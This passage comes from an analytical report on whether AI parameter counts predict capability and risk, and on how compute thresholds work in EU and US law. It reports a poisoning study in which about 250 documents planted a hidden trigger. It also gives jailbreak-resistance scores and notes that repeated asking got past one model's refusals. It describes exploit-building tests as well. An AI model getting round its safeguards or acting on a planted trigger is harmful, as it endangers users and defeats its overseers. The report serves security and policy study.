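| Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

Size is more closely related to scores here. The total accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and the active count for about 42 percent. Without one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the total accounts for only about a third. A recent model's total would help predict its score, but the prediction could be far off. Mistral Large 4 is the second-largest model in the table but scores below five smaller ones. The dense Qwen3.8 27B outscores Beam 1.0, which has more than eighteen times as many parameters.

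The score also depends on how long the model may reason. Moonshot AI's original Kimi K3 scores 17 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting, below the median of 23 for open models with more than 150 billion parameters. K3 and K3.1 Pro have the same total and active parameter counts, so the gap between 17 and K3.1 Pro's 46 comes entirely from further training and the computing power spent on each answer.

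Artificial Analysis also publishes a second measure, the Progress Index, which uses the same kind of statistics as Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists two of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models with nearly equal scores. One has 2.4 trillion total parameters, with 95 billion active, and scores 318. The other, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 180 billion total parameters, with 6 billion active, and scores 320. The smaller model may have a newer design, as its name suggests, which would make this another case of a model's date mattering more than its size.

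### The densing law

Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest tried to put a rate on this trend. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, first posted in December 2024, Xiao, Cai and colleagues defined a model's "capability density":

```
density = effective parameters / actual parameters
```

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference family of models would need to reach the same benchmark scores. Its density is that number divided by its actual parameter count, so a model with 3 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2. One study found that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a developer could match a given score with half the parameters after 3.5 months and less than a tenth after a year.

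Epoch AI's scores broadly support this rate. Llama 3 8B came out nine months after Llama 2 70B and scores 115.9 against 113.1, with about a ninth of the parameters. The law predicts a sixfold reduction over nine months, so Meta did somewhat better.

There are good reasons to doubt that the measured rate reflects general capability. The study used public benchmarks, and developers can train small models on material that resembles them. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. A model's density can therefore rise more on the tests than in ordinary use. The result also depends on which reference family is used, and it follows the densest model at each date, which may be unusual.

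The law can't hold for every ability either, since Li found no improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size can recall. If the law continued to hold until December 2026, a model with about 21 million parameters would match Llama 2 70B. Researchers have estimated that models can store two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the smaller model would have room for 5 to 10 megabytes of facts, which seems far too little. The densing law is probably best read as a description of how fast small models improved on certain skills over a couple of years.

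### The case for size

When one developer trains models of several sizes by the same method at the same time, the larger ones nearly always perform better. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's first LLaMA models score 95.6, 99.6, 106.6 and 109.3 at 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 2 scores 119.5 at 9 billion and 122.5 at 27 billion. The one exception among Meta's models is the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scores a point below the 13-billion version, well within the margin of error.

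The gains are large at first but then shrink. Llama 3.1 gained ten points between 8 and 70 billion parameters but only 3.5 more between 70 and 405 billion.

These families are dense, so they provide limited evidence about headline totals. When a developer trains dense models of different sizes on similar amounts of text, compute rises in step with size. Epoch AI estimates that the three Llama 3.1 models took 1.2, 7.9 and 38 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The bigger models had both more parameters and more training compute, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributed. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer can raise the total without the extra compute, and scaling laws for such models suggest that doing so while keeping the number of parameters used per token fixed brings a modest gain.

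Kimi K3 is the best recent example for those who argue that size tracks capability. At its launch in July 2026, it scored 57 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, third among all models and first among open ones. Artificial Analysis counted about 132 million output tokens for K3 over the whole test suite, compared with 166 million for its predecessor, K2.6. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, has the same parameter counts and led the next-best open-weight model by 13 points in the late-2026 comparison.

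But Moonshot AI changed much more than the total. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2. Moonshot AI also claims, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, that K3 improves overall scaling efficiency by about 2.5 times, so it should get more out of the same resources. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discounted the benchmark results and thought K3's practical performance was about what one would expect from a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters. He also reported that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put K3 exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. If that score holds up, a model 2.8 times as large as K2.6 scored about what its release date alone would have predicted. The extra size may have been needed to stay on the trend, since Moonshot AI would have had to find the improvement somewhere.

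Large models seem to be back at the top. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the three best open-weight models all had more than a trillion parameters. K2.6 led with 54 points on the Intelligence Index, up from 22 for the best open-weight model a year earlier, a version of DeepSeek V3. Size explains little of that gain, since K2.6 has only about 50% more total parameters than DeepSeek V3 and slightly fewer active ones. But a total above a trillion had become normal for open models competing for first place.

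The evidence is weaker for closed models, because the only figures for their size are outside estimates or developers' own claims. According to Musk, Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a base of 3 trillion parameters, yet Grok 4 scores eight points higher on Epoch AI's index.

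## Are models with more parameters more dangerous?

The danger a model poses depends on what it can do, who can access it, what tools and autonomy its users give it, what safeguards it has and how widely people use it. A parameter count provides information about only some of these factors.

| Part of the risk | What the total can indicate |
|---|---|
| What the model can do | Something, but less than its release date does |
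| Who can get it | For an open-weight model, who has enough memory to run it |
| Tools and autonomy | Nothing |
| Safeguards | Nothing |
| How widely people use it | A little, because memory costs money |

Two models with similar hacking abilities can pose different risks, depending on their safeguards and who can use them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can both build an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw, with little human help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and let anyone download it about two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between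 64 and 100 percent of the time and never got past those of the Claude models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had already found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed help with building exploits.

A Chinese commentary in TMTPost argues that harm depends on "capability × autonomy" rather than parameter count. It cites a 2024 experiment at the University of Illinois, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. With the same parameters in both tests, GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of 15 known software flaws when the researchers gave it the public description of each flaw, and 7 percent without the descriptions.

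More computing time has a similar effect. Lyptus Research measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model could use ten million tokens per task instead of two million. More generally, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber defence, treats the unit of risk as the whole system, meaning the model, its tools, its autonomy and the software that runs it.

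### Persuasion

The best evidence on whether larger models are more dangerous concerns political persuasion, because researchers have run the same experiment on many models of different sizes. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested 24 language models, ranging from one with roughly 70 million parameters to frontier models such as GPT-4. The models wrote 720 messages on ten American political issues. The researchers then showed the messages to 25,982 people in a randomised survey experiment and estimated how far each model's messages moved opinion.

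Persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of model size:

```
persuasive effect ≈ a + b × log10(size)
```

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds the same amount, b, to the effect. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters increases the effect as much as going from 70 to 700 billion, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters. The frontier models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

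Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at why larger models did better. The advantage seemed to come from writing coherent messages that stayed on topic. Once a model can do this reliably, making it larger adds little. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes another study in which a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at adjusting its persuasiveness when told to.

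A single message is a limited test of persuasion because a chatbot can also answer objections. The same group therefore ran a larger study of conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covered nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues, and measured scale by training compute instead of parameters. A tenfold increase in compute added about 1.6 percentage points to the average shift in opinion. Post-training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the choice of prompt raised persuasiveness by up to 27 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

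With extra training for persuasion, Llama 3.1 8B became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, which Erdil estimated to have around 200 billion parameters. An organisation that wants a persuasive chatbot can therefore download a small model and train it further, and a rule or reader that considers only size would miss the risk. Size can still matter, because its effect can add to that of post-training, but post-training can close the gap in persuasiveness between a small and a large model.

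### Hacking

Hacking ability depends more on the model than persuasion does, and the differences are large even among open-weight models of known size.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reports results for two tests. In ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, a model tries to build exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and a model's score is the average number of steps it completes in ten attempts.

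| Model | Released | Total parameters | ExploitBench | Steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 753 billion | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 32% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 753 billion | 54.4% | not tested |

Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2 and beat it on both tests. It also finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.3, which has the same parameter count as GLM-5.2, then scored much higher than either model on ExploitBench. Z.ai reported that score itself, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and may have run the test differently from the two governments. But Japan's AI Safety Institute separately found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of developing exploits as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超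 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai said the ability emerged during post-training.

The table takes GLM-5.3's size from Artificial Analysis, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, gives 320 billion parameters. If that figure were right, the model would have improved this much while shrinking by more than half, and parameter counts would look even less useful.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-5.2. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which had four levels of difficulty, from those a data analyst could manage to those that need ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro about as well as the older Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while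 V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not at the frontier even when it came out.

The smaller model was therefore more dangerous at hacking. It was also two months newer, which could explain some of the difference on the short tasks but probably not V4 Pro's poor result on the long one. AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them and a model may stall because it plans poorly, not because it lacks hacking skill. The simulated networks also have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

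V4 Pro was also cheap to run, despite its size. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the network simulation cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For someone planning many attacks, price may matter as much as skill, since they can afford to rerun a cheap model when it fails. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

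The strongest closed models remain ahead. In the joint test they reached step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average. On ExploitBench they achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. Z.ai's figures show that GLM-5.3 also trails in building attacks, though not in finding flaws. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, just above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But in a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

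TMTPost uses AISI's results to argue that size doesn't matter, saying that smaller open models are only four to seven months behind the larger Claude Fable 5. AISI actually compared the open models with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic hasn't published the size of any of these Claude models. The comparison can show that an open model caught up with a closed one, but not how much larger the closed one was.

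There is little evidence so far that these abilities have harmed ordinary people. Polls of American adults from June and September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But the second poll came only weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, and a poll of individuals would mostly miss attacks on companies.

### Biology

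Some of the models that worry biosecurity researchers have far fewer parameters than a chatbot. They learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text.

| Model | Developer | What it models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Google DeepMind | Protein structures | about 93 million |
| ESM-2 | Meta | Protein sequences | up to 15 billion |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale | Protein sequences, structures and functions | 1.4 to 98 billion |
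| Evo 2 | Arc Institute and partners | Genomes | up to 40 billion |

The largest ESM3 has about one-tenth as many total parameters as Kimi K2, and AlphaFold 2 has fewer than the first GPT. Biologists use such models to predict how a protein folds or how a change in a gene affects its function, which helps them design medicines, enzymes and vaccines. The concern is that such predictions could also help someone make a toxin or a pathogen more harmful.

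Protein models rank near the bottom of a parameter scale built around chatbots. But a chatbot has to use its parameters for grammar, law, cookery and computer code as well as biology, while a protein model uses all its parameters for proteins. A protein model can therefore be better at protein tasks than a larger chatbot, even though it would score nothing on a general benchmark because it can't answer questions in English. A model with a few billion parameters also fits on a single good graphics card.

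The training data may matter more than the size. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, so a model with the same 40 billion parameters that was trained on those genomes could pose a different risk. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules should consider the data a model was trained on as well as the model itself. Its example is image segmentation, the task of marking out the objects in a picture, which has military uses in targeting. A specialised model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test, against 73.4 for a general vision-and-language model with 3 billion. This compares only two models on one benchmark, so it doesn't show how often small specialised models outperform larger general ones.

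Researchers disagree about how much specialised biology models add to the danger. Gupta and colleagues point out that scientists have used computers to discover drugs since the 1980s, and that a fair assessment should count only what the new tools add. Turning a model's prediction into an organism also takes laboratory skill. These models are therefore more useful to an expert than to a novice, who would need someone to explain what to ask for and what the output meant.

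A general language model could provide some of that explanation, so size does play a limited role here. Biologists already use both kinds of model. Epoch AI found that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge the use of a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Anyone assessing the risk would have to consider the two together, and adding their parameter counts would give a meaningless number. Some rules therefore set a separate, much lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data.

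### Attacks on the model itself

A model can also be dangerous because people can tamper with it or trick it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger that made a model write gibberish. The number needed was nearly the same for every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models weren't harder to poison, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

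Size doesn't predict how well a model resists manipulation. The security company F5 scores models on how well they withstand common attempts to talk them into breaking their rules. In the July 2026 results from F5's *Chinese open weight AI models cybersecurity risks and rewards*, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored 81, and GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, scored 47. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, whose size is undisclosed, led with 93. F5 concluded that a model's provider, family and capability don't reliably predict its resistance.

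These scores matter less for a model that anyone can download. AISI notes that the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, or withdraw the model. None of this works once the weights are public, and anyone who has the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

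### Large models first, smaller ones within months

Size has more to do with danger when a new ability first appears. In the Illinois experiment, GPT-4, probably the largest model of its time, could exploit some of the 15 flaws, while GPT-3.5 and every open-weight model tested could exploit none. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar sequence on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed frontier models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model, followed in July.

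Size and capability tend to go together partly because companies with the most computing power can train both the biggest models and the best ones. New abilities may therefore appear in large models without the parameters having caused them. A reader with no other information can still use size as a hint about which models to watch.

The lead doesn't last long. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking:

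| Measured by | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Releases of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Several | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch AI counted from different dates, which may be why the gap seems to widen again between July and October in the last two rows. AISI measured the time between the release of an open model and the release of the closed model it matched. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry counted back from October to when the closed frontier was at the level of the best open model. On the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4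 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting from the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August instead gives a lag of roughly four to six months, close to AISI's result.

The measured lag of open-weight models keeps growing until the next one comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the public lag probably understates the true one.

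In July AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the big jump in hacking ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. GLM-5.3 came close within about four months. Its score of 160 is five points below that of Mythos Preview, but the top score among closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores on the index rest on only a few tests.

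All these lags compare open models with closed ones, not small models with large ones. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is small only next to Kimi K3 and the trillions of parameters that outsiders attribute to the leading closed models. Epoch AI measured the lag for really small models more directly, finding in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. That finding covers general performance, and hacking ability may not follow the same schedule, particularly for the long attacks on which smaller models still fail.

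If smaller models gain the same dangerous abilities over time, a parameter count predictably becomes less useful for judging who can misuse them. When a large model first acquires such an ability, few models have it, and anyone who obtained the weights of one would still need a server with enough memory to run it. Some months later, a developer releases a model with the same ability and half or a quarter of the parameters, perhaps with the help of distillation from the larger one. After a year, a model with the ability may run on a desktop computer, so the size of the first model no longer limits who can use the ability.

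According to AISI, the interval is valuable because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. Developers can extend it by restricting access to a model of any size. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Once the company released the weights, it could not recall the model.

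## Do compute thresholds pick out the right models?

Governments want to identify potentially dangerous AI models before release, when there may be nothing yet to test. Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels included parameter counts in their definitions of such models but tied the heaviest duties to training compute, so some models with very large parameter counts fall outside the strictest rules.

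### Parameter counts in the law

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered "dual-use foundation models". Such a model had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", be trained on broad data, and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The drafters didn't say whether they meant total or active parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion total and 5 billion active parameters, would have met the size condition only if they meant total parameters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

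The European Union's AI Act mentions parameters in two places. Recital 98, which guides interpretation but imposes no duties, suggests treating a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). Annex XIII lists what the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The list starts with the number of parameters, followed by criteria including training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. Neither passage distinguishes total from active parameters.

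Chinese legal scholars took a similar approach in a draft AI law they proposed in 2024. The draft would single out foundation models that reach a certain level of "compute, parameters, or scale of use", according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues.

In July 2025 the Commission replaced the billion-parameter test with a compute figure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission preferred compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure. For a dense model with a billion parameters, the two tests agree at about 17 trillion training tokens:

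```
6 × 1 billion parameters × 16.7 trillion tokens ≈ 10^23 FLOP
```

For very sparse models, the parameter and compute tests can give opposite results. Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion parameters, ten thousand times the one billion in Recital 98, but the GPUs that trained it could have done at most 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the Commission's threshold.

The European Commission's guidelines treat their compute threshold for general-purpose AI models as only a starting point. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model counts even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" and says it may use benchmarks in future. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

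### The compute lines

The table lists the main legal thresholds and where they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Main duties above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Document the model, follow copyright law, summarise the training data | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
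| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results | Revoked in 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | The same | Revoked in 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

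The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the duties already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

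California's bill SB 1047 initially set a threshold of 10^26 operations and later added a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he doubted that cost and computation were the right basis for regulation. SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the 10^26 threshold but reserves some duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

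The biological line in Biden's order was a thousand times lower than the general one because specialised biology models are small. The largest ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. That would have exceeded the biological line about tenfold but reached only about a hundredth of the general one. No rule in the table that is now in force replaces the biological line. The EU's 10^23 line doesn't cover ESM3, because ESM3 generates proteins, not language, images or video.

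### Two ways to measure training compute

A study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, compared two ways of measuring compute. The first one, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe it, starts from the hardware:

```
compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × training time × utilisation
```

The second is the standard formula, six times active parameters times training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how one can check the other. With 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak speed close to 10^15 operations per second, and language-model training usually achieves between 20 and 60 percent of peak speed. At 40 percent:

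```
speed of the cluster = 16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4    ≈ 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second
time needed          = 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 6.6 × 10^18 ≈ 5.8 million seconds ≈ 67 days
```

That falls within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give for a modern training run, so the two methods are consistent. A more detailed count that includes the extra work long texts require comes to 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 percent higher. Across 23 models with both figures, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

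The hardware method doesn't require a company to reveal its model's design or the size of its dataset, and it captures unusual training methods automatically. But only the parameter method can separate the compute used for one technique from that used for another. The study recommends that developers report both estimates, so that a large gap between them prompts a closer look.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter method of estimating training compute works only with the active parameter count. Using Kimi K2's total count instead would make the estimate about 31 times too high. A hardware estimate would expose the mistake, because the methods usually differ by far less than that.

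### Which models cross the lines

The table applies the formula to pre-training alone and shows the effect the error would have. The Apertus figure is the developers' own count, and the GPT-4.5 figure is an estimate by Epoch AI.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Highest line crossed | Compute if one wrongly used the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
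| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 70 billion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | no change |
| Kimi K3, if trained on as many tokens as K2 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 | no change |
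| GPT-4.5 | not published | not published | 3.8 × 10^26 | 10^26 | – |

The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations covers Llama 3.1 405B, which has 0.4 trillion parameters, but not Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion, based on pre-training compute. If compute were calculated from total rather than active parameters, every mixture-of-experts model in the table would exceed the threshold, and Kimi K2 would appear to have used more than twice as much compute as Llama.

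Kimi K3 is close to the threshold. With 104 billion active parameters, it would reach 10^25 operations after training on about 16.0 trillion tokens. If it trained on 15.5 trillion, as K2 did, it would fall about 3 percent short. But developers have used far more, including 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, so K3 may well exceed the threshold.

The threshold also doesn't separate these models by capability. Kimi K2 is below it but scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than Llama 3.1 405B, which is above it. Kimi K2 came out a year later and was trained more efficiently, with less compute.

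The Commission can still designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk under the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters. Kimi K2's total parameter count could therefore support designation, even though the compute formula doesn't use it.

### What post-training adds

Post-training used to take too little compute to change which side of a threshold a model fell on. Erben and colleagues estimated that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B on selected examples took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 percent of pre-training compute. A year earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) had put the usual share at around 1 percent and the largest they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, at about 14 percent. The share for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, was roughly 20 percent.

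How much reinforcement learning matters depends on how close the model already is to a compute threshold. Kimi K2 is 7 × 10^24 FLOP short of the EU's. At about ten operations per active parameter per generated token, it would have to generate about 22 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning to make up the difference, more than it was pre-trained on. If Kimi K3 had trained on only 15.5 trillion tokens, generating about 315 billion tokens would be enough to reach the threshold.

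Officials and researchers disagree about whether post-training should count toward compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the laws relating compute to performance describe pre-training, and that other companies fine-tune a finished model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep measuring its compute. The EU counts all compute meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. California also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The broader definition seems better now that developers use so much more compute for reinforcement learning, since a rule based on pre-training alone would give them a reason to move compute to post-training.

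The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the developer of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For Kimi K2, a third is about 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning has usually taken 1 to 20 percent of the original compute, so most modifications fall below the threshold, probably including the extra training that made Llama 3.1 8B so persuasive.

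### The case for counting compute

Two papers, one by Heim and Koessler and the other by Pistillo and colleagues, make the fullest case for thresholds. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, co-wrote both papers and the Joint Research Centre study, so the three are not independent.

The argument for compute thresholds starts from the premise that developers need compute to build a capable model. Scaling laws show that loss falls predictably as pre-training compute rises, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and more people will rely on it, so its failures will do more damage. No other measure available so early has such a well-documented connection with what a model can do.

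Compute is also easy to plan and count. A company about to spend millions of dollars on a training run knows roughly how many operations it will need, so a regulator can learn about a model before it exists. Erben and colleagues think a developer could be sure, one to three weeks before the final pre-training run starts, that it will cross a threshold. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards against the number of chips and the length of the run, without seeing the model's design.

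A parameter count shares some of these advantages, since a developer chooses it before training and anyone with the weights can check it. But a developer can easily change the total, as SK Telecom did with A.X K2. Reducing compute to avoid a threshold is less useful because, with the same methods, it produces a worse model, which is also likely to be less dangerous.

Finally, compute costs money, so a threshold exempts universities and small companies without anyone having to define them. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (calculated from 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens). At that price per FLOP, crossing the EU's 10^25 line would cost about $17 million, which a well-funded startup could afford.

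Outsiders can check compute in principle, but so far regulators mostly take developers' word for it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical way to verify a reported figure or find an undeclared training run. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, keeping a register of large clusters, and protecting employees who report violations. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in an AI policy newsletter, considers hidden training runs unlikely because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model while lying to a government that would probably find out.

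### The problem of falling costs

The policy writer Dean Ball argued against thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, April 2024). American law regulates banks more strictly as they get bigger, which works reasonably well because banks want to grow. But compute is a cost that companies try to cut even without regulation, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so.

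Ball thought a regulator could either keep raising the threshold to follow the largest models or leave it alone. A rising threshold would cover only the biggest companies, while smaller ones would reach the same capabilities shortly afterwards with less compute. A fixed threshold would eventually cover much of the industry as chips became cheaper.

Some of Ball's evidence is weaker than the argument. The essay cites a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. The smaller model could have trained on far more text, so the difference in size doesn't show how much compute Cohere saved. Kimi K2 is better evidence because it scores well above Llama 3.1 405B and used about a twelfth as much pre-training compute.

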